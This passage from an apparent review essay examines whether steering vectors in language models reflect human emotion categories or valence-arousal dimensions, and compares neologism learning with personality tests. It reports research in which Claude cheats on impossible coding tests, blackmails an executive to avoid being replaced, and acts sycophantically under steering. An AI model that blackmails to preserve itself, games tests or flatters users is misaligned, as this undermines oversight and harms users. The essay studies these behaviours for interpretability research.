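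This looks like 35 separate confirmations, but a single axis would produce the same pattern. Suppose that Claude's preference rises steadily along one direction *g*, and that activations for different activities vary equally in all directions. Then for any vector *v*

*correlation with preference = (g·v) ÷ (|g| × |v|)*

*effect of steering = strength × (g·v) ÷ |v|*

The second quantity is the first multiplied by a constant, so the correlation between them would be 1. That would be true whether *g* was valence or something else, such as how appropriate an activity is for an AI assistant. The real correlation is presumably lower because of noise and because the assumptions are only roughly right. The researchers also chose the 35 vectors to include some that correlate positively with preference and some that correlate negatively, which tends to raise the overall correlation.

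A more informative test would be to predict each vector's effect from a human rating of its valence and see what the rating doesn't explain. If "hostile" and "sad" had similar ratings but very different effects, valence could not be the whole explanation.

There is good evidence that one valence vector can change a model's choices without any emotion categories. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built the vector by averaging passages about four pleasant states, including relief and serenity, and subtracting the average of passages about four unpleasant ones, including dread and frustration. They had a model write about visiting two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". They ran the same text through the model again, adding the vector only at the passages about one of the zones. Then they turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would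 like to continue in.

In five of the seven open models, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it favour the other. The visible text was always the same, so the difference came from the model's stored computations on the earlier text. Vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow had smaller effects in those five models. These vectors are better controls than random directions because they have a meaning the model can represent.

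Berg and Kaiser also rewrote the passages so that a woman named Maya visited the zones. In the three models they tested, steering during her visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits did. The vector seems to mark a place as good or bad for anyone. The researchers who steered Claude added "hostile" at the words describing an activity, so it may have worked similarly, by making the activity look bad.

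### Unpleasant emotions with different effects

If only valence mattered, vectors for fear, anger, desperation and sadness should change behaviour in the same direction. Sofroniew and colleagues tested several such vectors on behaviours that developers want to prevent.

The results for sycophancy mostly fit valence. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more likely to go along with a user's implausible beliefs, and subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. With "loving" added, Claude encouraged a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made Claude harsher, but had mixed effects on sycophancy.

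In another experiment, Claude had to write code for seven tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. As the strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to 70 per cent. Over the same range for "calm", the rate fell from about 65 to 10 per cent. Desperation and calm differ in both valence and arousal, so a single axis between them could explain both results.

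The transcripts suggest that the two vectors aren't simply opposites, though. On a task that involved adding up a list of numbers, Claude cheated 30 per cent of the time without steering and 100 per cent of the time after the researchers either added "desperate" or subtracted "calm". Subtracting "calm" produced capital letters and outbursts, while the example for adding "desperate" shows no clear sign of emotion. The stories used to create the "desperate" vector include a man pawning his belongings after his rent cheque bounces and an athlete begging for another trial. The description "has run out of acceptable options" might fit the direction as well as "desperate" does.

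The blackmail experiment is the best evidence for finer distinctions. Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version readily recognised the test and so did not blackmail anyone. Without steering, the early version chose blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Adding "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72 per cent, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66 per cent. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" lowered it to zero.

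Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the researchers conclude that valence alone is not enough to drive the behaviour. Valence and arousal together don't seem to be enough either. Nervousness and desperation are both unpleasant and agitated, so if only valence and arousal mattered, subtracting either one should have had a similar effect. But subtracting "desperate" reduced blackmail, while subtracting "nervous" increased it. With "nervous" subtracted, Claude sounded confident and expressed few moral reservations.

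A lower rate of blackmail doesn't always mean better behaviour. Blackmail peaked when the researchers added "angry" at a strength of about 0.025. At 0.1, Claude reacted so angrily that it told the whole company about the affair, which didn't count as blackmail. In the main results, the researchers also compared emotion vectors with one another rather than with placebo vectors, so "happy" and "sad" may have reduced blackmail only because any unrelated vector would make it harder for Claude to carry out a complicated plan.

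Anger and fear offer a cleaner comparison because they are close together on Russell's circle, but angry people tend to take more risks and frightened people fewer. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked Qwen3-4B to choose between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. When a prompt told the model to be afraid, it almost never gambled, and when a prompt told it to be angry, it gambled even when the gamble paid less on average. Steering shifted the model's choices in the same directions as these emotions shift people's, but less strongly and less reliably than the prompts did.

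The "anger" vector matched human behavior less well in a task about welfare payments. Angry people give less to welfare recipients than people in a neutral mood, while sad people give more. Steering the model with either "anger" or "sadness" made it give more. Tak and colleagues suggest that the vector may mix anger between individuals, such as anger at a colleague who takes the credit, with moral outrage, such as anger at a wrongful conviction. Only moral outrage gives much reason to be generous to strangers.

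Even a reliable difference between anger and fear would not show that the model uses categories, because a dominance axis could separate them. The same axis might also separate desperation from nervousness, though it is less obvious how. These experiments are good evidence that valence and arousal are not a complete account, but much weaker evidence for Ekman's families over an account with three or four dimensions.

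### Steering along valence and arousal

Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along the valence and arousal axes they had fitted in it. On neutral prompts, the strongest valence steering moved the rated valence of the model's text by about 0.75 points in either direction on a five-point scale. Arousal steering raised rated arousal by 0.50 or lowered it by 0.16, and hardly affected valence. But steering towards positive valence also raised arousal by 0.49, so the two axes can't be steered fully independently.

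Steering arousal had large effects on refusals at the highest strengths. Raising it cut refusals of harmful requests from 87 to about 5 per cent, and lowering it increased refusals of a set of mostly harmless requests from 8 to 86 per cent. But between 29 and 71 per cent of the output at those strengths was abnormal. At a strength of 0.10, where almost all the output was normal, there was still an effect, but it was much smaller. Raising arousal reduced refusals of harmful requests from 86.5 to 82.5 per cent, and lowering it increased them to 90.0 per cent.

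Steering along the axes also changed how often the model agreed with a user's stated opinion. On one set of political questions, agreement fell from 78 to 61 per cent with lower arousal and to 47 per cent with more negative valence. The model may not have become more independent, because on questions with two possible answers, a model that ignored the user's opinion and guessed would agree about half the time.

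Sun and colleagues explain the effects through individual words. Most of Llama's refusals begin with "I", usually "I can't", while compliant answers often begin with "Here" or "Yes". These words lie in different parts of the valence-arousal plane, so steering makes some more likely than others. To test this, the researchers fixed the scores of 21 such words at their values for the start of the reply. Even without steering, this reduced refusals from 86.5 to 26 per cent. If this explanation is right, steering towards lower arousal increases refusals because that direction happens to favour the words used to refuse, and the model need not be responding as if its mood had changed.

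A direction computed from refusals themselves is almost at right angles to the valence-arousal plane. Subtracting it reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests to 2 per cent, while arousal steering at the same strength reduced it only to 59.5 per cent. Since both interventions reduce refusals, the success of one doesn't show how the model normally produces them.

Sun and colleagues also steered with six individual emotion vectors, and these results are hard to explain with two axes. They asked the model to rate each emotion from −1 to 1 for valence and arousal:

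| Vector added | Valence | Arousal | Refusals at strength 0.10 | Refusals at strength 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Disgust | −0.80 | 0.73 | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 | 93.0% | 98.5% |
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 | 90.5% | 93.8% |

Every emotion vector increased refusals. Joy and excitement have high arousal, so based on the results for the arousal axis, their vectors should have reduced refusals. Sun and colleagues say that each emotion vector is a mixture of valence and arousal, but that doesn't explain why the joy and sadness vectors both increased refusals.

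The way they computed the vectors is a likelier explanation. They subtracted the average activation for neutral texts, so all six vectors contain whatever distinguishes emotional comments from neutral ones. Before finding the axes, they subtracted the average of the emotion vectors, which removes most of this shared part. Steering with "joy" therefore adds something that steering along the axes does not, and it needn't be specific to joy.

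None of the nine placebo directions had much effect on refusals or agreement. Three lay inside the valence-arousal plane, three were at right angles to it and three were entirely random. It is puzzling that the first three did so little, because any direction inside the plane is a combination of valence and arousal and should have had an effect unless the two happened to cancel out.

### Removing a direction

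Adding a vector shows what a model can be made to do. To find out what it normally relies on, researchers can remove a direction and see what gets worse. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tried this on two small Qwen2.5 models that had to classify tweets as positive or negative. They computed vectors for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust, and removed the whole space that these span:

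*new activation = old activation − β × (part of old activation inside the emotion space)*

With β = 1, the formula removes that part completely. A random space with the same number of dimensions usually contains a smaller part of the activation, so removing it disturbs the model less. The researchers therefore set β separately for each tweet to make the two disturbances as equal as possible. Removing emotion directions then lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random ones did in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger one.

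These differences amount to about 14 and 7 of the 600 tweets. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Khan and colleagues do not claim "a uniquely emotional mechanism". Four of the emotions are pleasant and four unpleasant, and the task was to distinguish positive from negative, so removing valence alone might have caused the entire loss. Removing everything in the emotion space except valence would have been a useful further test.

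A direction can also work well for steering without being important to the model's ordinary behaviour. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models move through a maze described in text. An unavoidable wind would carry the model to a square where it either gained or lost 15 points, and sometimes a message announced the destination three moves ahead. The researchers computed a direction from the difference between good and bad outcomes.

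Adding the direction to Qwen3-4B changed 3.8 per cent of its moves, compared with at most 1 per cent for each of eight random directions, which counts as successful steering by the usual standard. But removing the direction barely changed how differently the model reacted to good and bad announcements. The difference was 0.313 with the direction intact and 0.303 with it removed, so the model's reactions depended mostly on something else, at least at the layer tested. After further training on the maze with rewards, removing outcome directions at three layers reduced the difference by 19 per cent, compared with 2 per cent before that training.

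"Valence" may not be the right name for the direction either. When Li and colleagues computed the direction from cases with an announcement and applied it to cases without one, it lost about half to three-quarters of its ability to separate good outcomes from bad, even though the model was given the same score in both. Expectation mattered as well as outcome, as appraisal theorists might predict. So matching a steering effect to the right label is a problem for dimensions as well as categories.

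### Splitting an emotion vector in two

A better experiment would divide each emotion vector into the part that valence and arousal can account for and the part they can't. Let *a* and *b* be valence and arousal directions with length 1, at right angles to each other. For an emotion vector *v*

*plane part: p = (v·a)a + (v·b)b*

*remainder: r = v − p*

The researcher then steers with *p ÷ |p|* and *r ÷ |r|* in turn, using the same strength for each so that both steering vectors have the same length.

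Suppose activations had only three dimensions, with valence first, arousal second and something unknown third. Let the "angry" vector be (−2, 2, 1) and the "afraid" vector be (−2, 2, −1). Both have the same part in the valence-arousal plane, (−2, 2, 0), so steering with that part alone has the same effect on risk-taking for both emotions. If steering with the whole "angry" vector makes the model take more risks and steering with the whole "afraid" vector makes it take fewer, the difference must come from the remainders, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1).

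Scaling the parts to equal length makes the comparison fair but exaggerates small remainders. In this example, the remainder is a third as long as the whole vector, so steering with it at the vector's full strength triples its original size. The researcher should therefore also test each part at its original size. The equal-length test shows whether the remainder can affect behaviour, and the original-size test shows how much it contributes to the whole vector's effect. When steering is weak, the effects of the two parts at their original sizes should add up to the effect of the whole vector.

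The remainder also needs placebos. The remainder from an invented emotion would be a stricter placebo than a random direction. It would also be useful to combine the plane part of "afraid" with the remainder of "angry". If the model then behaves as it does with the ordinary "angry" vector, the remainder contains what separates anger from fear.

If the parts of the anger, fear, desperation and nervousness vectors that lie in the valence-arousal plane reproduced the vectors' different effects, a dimensional account would be enough for those behaviours. If only the remainders did, valence and arousal would not be enough. The remainders might still reflect another dimension, so the researcher would have to add a dominance direction and repeat the test. The case for categories would be strong only if the remainders kept their effects after the researcher had removed every plausible dimension.

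Nobody appears to have published this test. Sun and colleagues come closest. They steered with both emotion vectors and axes but did not split the vectors. Van der Ben and colleagues list steering along the valence direction as a next step for their models.

In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that the length of an emotion vector correlates at 0.41 with its position on the valence axis, so adding vectors at their original lengths would tend to steer more strongly for pleasant emotions. A poor arousal axis is a more serious problem, because any arousal it fails to capture will stay in the remainder and make categories look more important than they are. Sun and colleagues' arousal axis would be a risky choice, because it matched human ratings of isolated words poorly.

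It is also hard to choose emotions that differ only in the intended way. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) planned to compare fear with sadness in a model that accepts images, because fear should have higher arousal. But people rated the sad images as slightly more arousing than the frightening ones (3.75 compared with 3.41) and also more unpleasant. Anyone running the split test should measure valence and arousal in the actual stories or images instead of relying on the emotion words.

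### The dispute over functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on people's and produced through representations of emotion concepts. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) say this term is too strong. Both are psychologists and judge the representations by what emotions do in living things. They argue that emotions involve interpreting situations flexibly and then reorganising attention, decision speed and readiness to act.

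Goldenberg and Gross, like Barrett, hold that instances of one emotion share no consistent signature in the brain. They therefore think that a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of what the word "fear" means than like an emotion. But the consistency may come from averaging across the stories, since averaging brain scans of frightened people would also produce a single pattern.

Goldenberg and Gross also say that Claude's emotion representations change its output without narrowing its attention or speeding up its decisions. They attribute the rise in blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent to adding "desperate" while subtracting "calm", although adding "desperate" was enough to produce it. The Anthropic researchers could reply that they never claimed the representations had these effects on attention or decisions, and that their definition requires only an influence on behaviour.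 This reply is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't settle whether "emotion" is the best word for what they defined.

They could also question whether the reorganisation is absent. A language model performs the same sequence of operations for every token, but the weight it gives to each earlier word depends on its activations, so an emotion vector could change what the model attends to. Goldenberg and Gross present no measurements of this. A model can also use more or less text to reach a decision, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "unsettled" and "paranoid" vectors were active when Claude repeatedly rechecked its answers. They also point out that a model can look up earlier parts of a conversation when it needs them, so persistence may not require a constant state. Berg and Kaiser's experiment gives this some support, because steering continued to affect the models'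 choices after it was switched off.

The functional standard could improve the search for categories even if no model fully meets it. Goldenberg and Gross say that fear draws attention to threats, while anger increases sensitivity to violations of norms. A researcher could give a model a document containing both a safety hazard and an unfair decision, steer it with the "afraid" or "angry" vector, and measure which passage it attends to more. Valence and arousal alone would predict similar results for the two vectors. Different results would be better evidence for a distinction between fear and anger than a change in the tone of the model's writing.

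## Building terms from the model instead of borrowing them from psychology

People named every vector in the steering experiments, using words such as "desperate", and other names might have fitted better. Researchers could instead find a distinction the model makes and then name it. They have tried this by training new words into language models and by writing personality tests specifically for them.

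### Training a new word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, even where they seem to share one. One of their examples is a unit in an OpenAI network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Researchers called it a "sentiment neuron", which encourages people to assume that it works like the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind researchers that they still have to find out how the unit's concept differs from the human one.

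The strongest evidence they cite for unfamiliar machine concepts comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world title. If a machine can have chess concepts that the best human players lack, a language model might have concepts that English has no word for.

Hewitt and colleagues add a row of numbers for each new word to a model's embedding table, put the word into prompts, and give each prompt a preferred answer and a rejected one. They then adjust only the new row, roughly to make this difference as large as possible:

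*log P(preferred answer, given the prompt) − log P(rejected answer, given the prompt)*

The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent. The word comes to mean whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Like a difference of means, this method gives a result for any two sets of texts the researcher chooses.

### What the new words captured

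Hewitt and colleagues first trained a new word to replace "ensure" in instructions about length. When they asked Google's Gemma to "ensure" that an answer had 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, none of its answers in their test fell within the requested range. With the new word, its answers fell within the range much more often.

Another new word made Gemma's answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the right number within 100 tries. Random guessing would have a 69 per cent chance within ten. The new word raised Gemma's chance considerably. Length and variety are ordinary human concepts, though, so these experiments show that a new word can make a model follow an instruction better, but not that the word can name something unfamiliar.

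A third word came closer to expressing one of the model's own concepts. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Asking for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The high-scoring tiramisu recipe was effusive, while the opposite request produced a refusal. But "effusive" and "doesn't refuse" are English descriptions. The experiment would also have been more informative if it had compared the new word with the ordinary word "good".

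In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers. They also asked the model, Gemma 3 4B, what the words meant, and checked its descriptions by putting them into prompts in place of the new words.

On average, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. Long English descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83 per cent. English was nearly as good as the new words, which is not very surprising because the researchers had specified the concepts in English.

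Single-word synonyms did much worse, closing 39 per cent of the gap at best. Training has to start from some list of numbers, and Hewitt and colleagues used those for "accurate" or "single". Many of the synonyms seem to reflect these starting words rather than the concepts. Gemma's synonyms for the word that produced short answers included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". For a word that made it use "like" more often, they were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

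The best-known synonym is "lack", which Gemma gave for a word trained on single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and made answers from Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash much shorter too. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works on models but strikes people as unrelated. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this work, "lack" reproduced the new word's terse tone better than a request for a single sentence did.

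This may be less strange than it sounds, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also leave things out. "Lack" closed about 65 per cent of the gap in length, and "text", another of Gemma's synonyms, closed 60 per cent. Various odd requests may therefore make Gemma brief, though "record" made no difference.

The most ambitious new word was for answers that a stronger Gemini model would find more probable than Gemma's default answer, after adjusting for length. People can describe this concept but would struggle to recognise examples of it. Hewitt and colleagues trained the word, "likely", together with words for short answers and answers with many numbers:

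| New words in the prompt | Short answers | Answers with more numbers | Answers more probable under Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 74% | 33% | 72% |
| "likely" | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| "numerical" | 5% | 97% | 10% |
| "numerical" and "likely" | 4% | 77% | 24% |

"Likely" did much better than giving Gemma five examples in the prompt, which succeeded only 28 per cent of the time. But the word for "short" produced probable answers even more often than "likely" did, so much of what "likely" captured may be brevity. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adding "likely" to "numerical" did not make answers shorter. But it did make them less numerical, and answers with more numbers were rarely probable, so there is little sign that "likely" captured a further concept.

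Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) had similar trouble in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, where they trained one new word for short answers and another for child-friendly ones. Plain English instructions did about as well for short answers (55 words on average, compared with 53) and better for child-friendly ones. When asked about the child-friendly word, the model sometimes produced made-up terms such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect these were failed attempts to write the new word, which is a more likely explanation than a hidden concept.

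Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained words for undesirable behaviours. In their pilot tests, words learned only from requests like "give me a ~ answer" mostly failed as names, because the models could not reliably use them to recognise or compare examples. Words learned from direct questions about examples worked better, but even then the models' definitions ranged from partly faithful to unrelated. One model defined its word as "entity" or "object", apparently because training had started from "thing".

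None of these words has clearly captured a concept that people lacked. This is only weak evidence that there are no such concepts, because researchers chose nearly all the targets in advance. The chess result suggests that it would be better to look for something a model does well and people can't explain, then test whether people improve after learning the concept behind it.

### Giving language models human personality tests

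Personality researchers have gone further towards replacing a human taxonomy. The dominant human one is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists derived these traits by factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain why people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with another:

*answer = loading₁ × trait₁ + loading₂ × trait₂ + … + noise*

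A loading measures how strongly the answer to a questionnaire item depends on a trait. "I feel comfortable around people", for example, should have a high loading on extraversion and low loadings on the other four Big Five traits. If the loadings for a model's answers are very different from these, its average score on the extraversion items may not measure extraversion.

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compares the answers of 365 people to two questionnaires with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. On the questionnaire for HEXACO, a taxonomy of six personality traits, the expected structure fitted the people's answers only moderately well. For GPT-3.5 the analysis gave impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some questions every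 time, so the researchers could not analyse its answers. On the other questionnaire, about traits such as sadism and entitlement, the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had too little shared structure for factor analysis.

These failures are a good reason not to report a model's "psychopathy score", but they don't show that human traits are useless for describing models. HEXACO's six factors describe differences between people, while Peereboom and colleagues measured differences between repeated answers from the same model. The six factors probably wouldn't appear if one person filled in the form 400 times either.

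In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) created more meaningful variation by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a Big Five questionnaire as 100 different personas. No model's answers produced the five separate groups of questions found in people. This is better evidence of a mismatch, although persona details such as a love of hiking may have little to do with traits such as conscientiousness.

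Sühr and colleagues also found that models often agreed with opposite statements, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". They reversed the scores for one kind of statement so that both kinds should give the same average, then measured the difference between the averages. Always answering "strongly agree" would give a difference of 4. The difference averaged close to 0 for about a million people and ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 for the models. So part of a model's personality score may reflect only how many statements are worded positively.

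*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) defends giving human questionnaires to models. It argues that the factors needn't match those found in people if the scores are reliable, relate sensibly to other measures and predict behaviour. It also reports stronger signs of the expected structure in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. The defence is reasonable if the aim is to predict behaviour, but a score can do that without measuring the trait it is named after. The paper also suggests that researchers could develop tests tailored to language models.

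### A personality test written for language models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, developed such a test by writing 300 questions about behaviours that human questionnaires leave out, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each question 30 times, always in a new conversation. Contreras then ran a factor analysis on the 240 questions that asked for agreement with a statement, leaving out the 60 that described scenarios.

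Contreras chose five factors and kept the 100 questions that clearly belonged to one of them. Factors from half of the runs closely matched those from the other half, and most questions stayed on the same factor when he left out any one developer's models. But the five-factor model fitted the full pattern of answers poorly, which he says is typical of broad personality traits.

The factors come from the models' answers, but Contreras supplied much of the taxonomy. He wrote the questions about 12 kinds of behaviour that AI researchers already discussed. A standard statistical rule suggested 19 factors, but he considered interpretability when choosing the number. The analysis could regroup the 12 categories (one factor combined questions from 11 of them), but it could not find a trait that none of his questions covered. Contreras is careful to use "LLM-native" only to describe what the questions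 cover.

He also gave the models a Big Five questionnaire. None of the 25 correlations between the two sets of traits was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the largest was 0.53. The overlap may well be weak, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one, because with only 25 models a correlation had to reach about 0.59 to pass the strictest step of the correction.

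Contreras then compared the models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. The models wrote 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these, and three AI judges rated them all:

| Factor | What a high score means | Correlation of self-description with human ratings | Correlation of human ratings with AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
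| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-description and human ratings was only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Unreliable ratings can't fully explain the low correlation, because the ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Verbosity had the highest correlation, but even that estimate was very uncertain, and models that described themselves as verbose did not write noticeably more words.

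A model's self-description also depended on the kind of question. When Contreras measured the same behaviours with statements and with scenarios, the two methods ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07). Replacing human traits with model-specific ones did not remove this dependence. The five factors are therefore a stable description of how models respond to one kind of question, but probably not of how they generally behave.

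Researchers might do better to start with the 2,500 answers and look for the main ways models differ. They would still have to choose the requests and decide what to measure, but at least the taxonomy would come from behaviour.

### A model's concepts of other people's traits

Personality tests consist of questions about the model itself, but a model can represent how traits correlate in people without having those traits. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, studied such representations in Qwen 2.5-7B. They used people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters, taken from a public website, on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Two scales count as similar in the human data if the same characters score high on both.

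Geng and colleagues had Qwen respond to everyday scenarios as a character at one end of a scale or the other, and used the difference between the two average activations as the vector for that scale. They calculated the similarity of each of the 73,920 pairs of the 385 scales, both in the human ratings and in Qwen's vectors, and the two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.77. Two main directions in Qwen corresponded to warmth and competence, which psychologists had long found in people's impressions of one another. The vectors also produced character profiles from quotations by 256 other characters, and these profiles agreed with human ratings.

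Some of the agreement was built into the method. The prompts for each scale named the characters with the most extreme human ratings on it, so scales that people rated similarly would often have the same characters in their prompts. On 220 scales that Geng and colleagues could test with and without the names, removing them lowered the correlation from 0.775 to 0.635. That is still high, but the prompts still named the traits, and similar trait words tend to produce similar responses.

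This is good evidence that human trait words capture much of how Qwen represents personality in other people. It doesn't conflict with the poor results of personality tests, which concern how models answer questions about themselves. But it doesn't show that people's trait scales are the best ones for Qwen, because all 385 scales came from people.

In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) tried to find personality categories without using psychologists' groupings. They took 2,818 adjectives from the research that led to the Big Five, represented each with a text encoder, and used k-means to sort them into six clusters. The most cohesive cluster included "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent" and "unintelligent". Bouguettaya and Stuart suggest that basic features of the words drove the clustering,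 and these four all begin with a negative prefix.

The clusters also described differences between Reddit communities poorly, because one cluster accounted for over 83 per cent of the adjectives in most communities. The Big Five was more informative, showing, for example, that a forum on marriage had the most language about neuroticism. But this comparison favoured the Big Five, since the researchers represented it with 50 adjectives chosen to measure its traits. On a personality questionnaire, the Big Five fitted only slightly better than the clusters (0.312 compared with 0.308), even though the questionnaire was designed around it.

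The study shows that leaving out human categories does not guarantee better ones. It provides less evidence about what a language model might contain, because the encoder processed isolated adjectives instead of people behaving in particular ways. Geng and colleagues' results are also compatible with a lack of clear clusters, since traits can be consistently related without falling into separate groups.

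### Renaming "desperate"

A proposal on an online forum would apply the same idea to emotion. According to the proposal, some emotion vectors have functions specific to AI, and human emotion words are misleading names for them. For example, the "desperate" vector may represent the pursuit of a goal under severe constraints, and could be given a name without emotional associations.

The evidence comes mainly from Sofroniew and colleagues' blackmail experiment. Claude's published reasoning was long and full of distress when they subtracted the "calm" vector, but about half as long and more focused when they added the "desperate" vector. The argument is that desperate people tend to reason badly, so a vector that leaves reasoning intact must be doing something other than what desperation does in people.

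Two transcripts are far too few to establish this, since Claude's reasoning could differ as much between two runs with the same steering. Some desperate people also plan carefully. The proposal is still worth testing, because the stories used to build the "desperate" vector combined distress with a lack of acceptable options. Researchers could write some stories in which people calmly pursue a goal with few options left and others in which people are distressed but have no goal to pursue, then build a vector from each set. If only the vector from the calm stories increased cheating and blackmail, "desperate" would be a poor name for the cause. The emotion word would have much stronger support if only the vector from the distressed stories had that effect.

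### The case for human categories

Language models learn mostly from human writing, so human concepts are an obvious place to start. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so it is more likely than a language model to have unfamiliar concepts. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that much human structure carries over to language models, at least for personality.

Shared words also make mistakes easier to catch. If a researcher claims to have found an "afraid" vector, anyone can read the passages where it is most active and object that they express surprise instead. If the name is invented, only its inventors know what would count as a mistake. Shared words can also be used across models. Hollowell could look for the same 171 emotions in Gemma because the words mean something outside Claude. A trained new word is a list of numbers made for one model's embedding table, so it usually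 can't be used in another model.

People who want to make AI safer also need to look for particular risks, such as deception, hostility and flattery. They already describe these risks in human terms, as do laws and company policies. Someone monitoring a model for deception can't wait for an unlabelled search to produce a matching feature. Even Contreras, who set out to avoid human personality traits, based his questions on problems that AI researchers had already named.

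Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that English can already describe anything we could understand, using several words if necessary. They reply that long descriptions are hard to combine and reuse, and that it would be awkward to talk about buildings without the word "house". This is a fair argument for shortening a description once researchers have found a useful concept, but a weaker one for coining the word first, because people usually learn a new word through words they already know.

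The best argument against relying on human categories is that they can keep researchers from noticing what the categories leave out. Researchers who search for known risks will tend to find those and miss others. The comparison with human writing may also become less reassuring as developers train models more by rewarding successful results. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* gives this kind of training as one source of unfamiliar concepts. For example, a model could learn to distinguish tasks whose tests it can cheat from those whose tests it can't, and no list of emotions or personality traits would include that distinction.

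### Treating taxonomies as rival hypotheses

A middle position is to use human categories without assuming that they apply. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Zhicheng Lin (2027) argues that researchers must justify applying a psychological concept to a model, because a questionnaire validated for people may measure something else in a machine. For example, a model can agree with "I worry about the future" without having a body or a lasting self that could be threatened. Lin recommends "computational analogs", which keep a concept's role in a theory but allow for a different mechanism.

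An analog of desperation might be a state that arises when a model runs out of acceptable ways to reach a goal, and that makes it more likely to try unacceptable ones. This definition doesn't include bodily stress, and it leaves open whether the model feels anything. It can be tested, because the state should become stronger when a legitimate solution fails and weaker when the user offers another one, even if the user's tone stays the same.

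Those predictions would support the analog only if other descriptions predicted the same things less well. Researchers could record Claude's activations during impossible coding tasks and compare how well several measures predict when it will cheat: the "desperate" vector, valence and arousal, the vector from stories about calm people with few options, and autoencoder features selected without emotion words. They would choose the features on one set of tasks and test all the measures on another, with an invented emotion as a control.

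Several measures might work, and some would probably overlap. The researchers could leave out one at a time to see what each adds, as Shen and colleagues did for speech. If the predictions were just as good without the "desperate" vector, they wouldn't need the emotion word to explain cheating, though it might still help to explain how Claude writes about desperate people. If the unnamed features added something that none of the other measures captured, they would be worth studying and finding a new word for.
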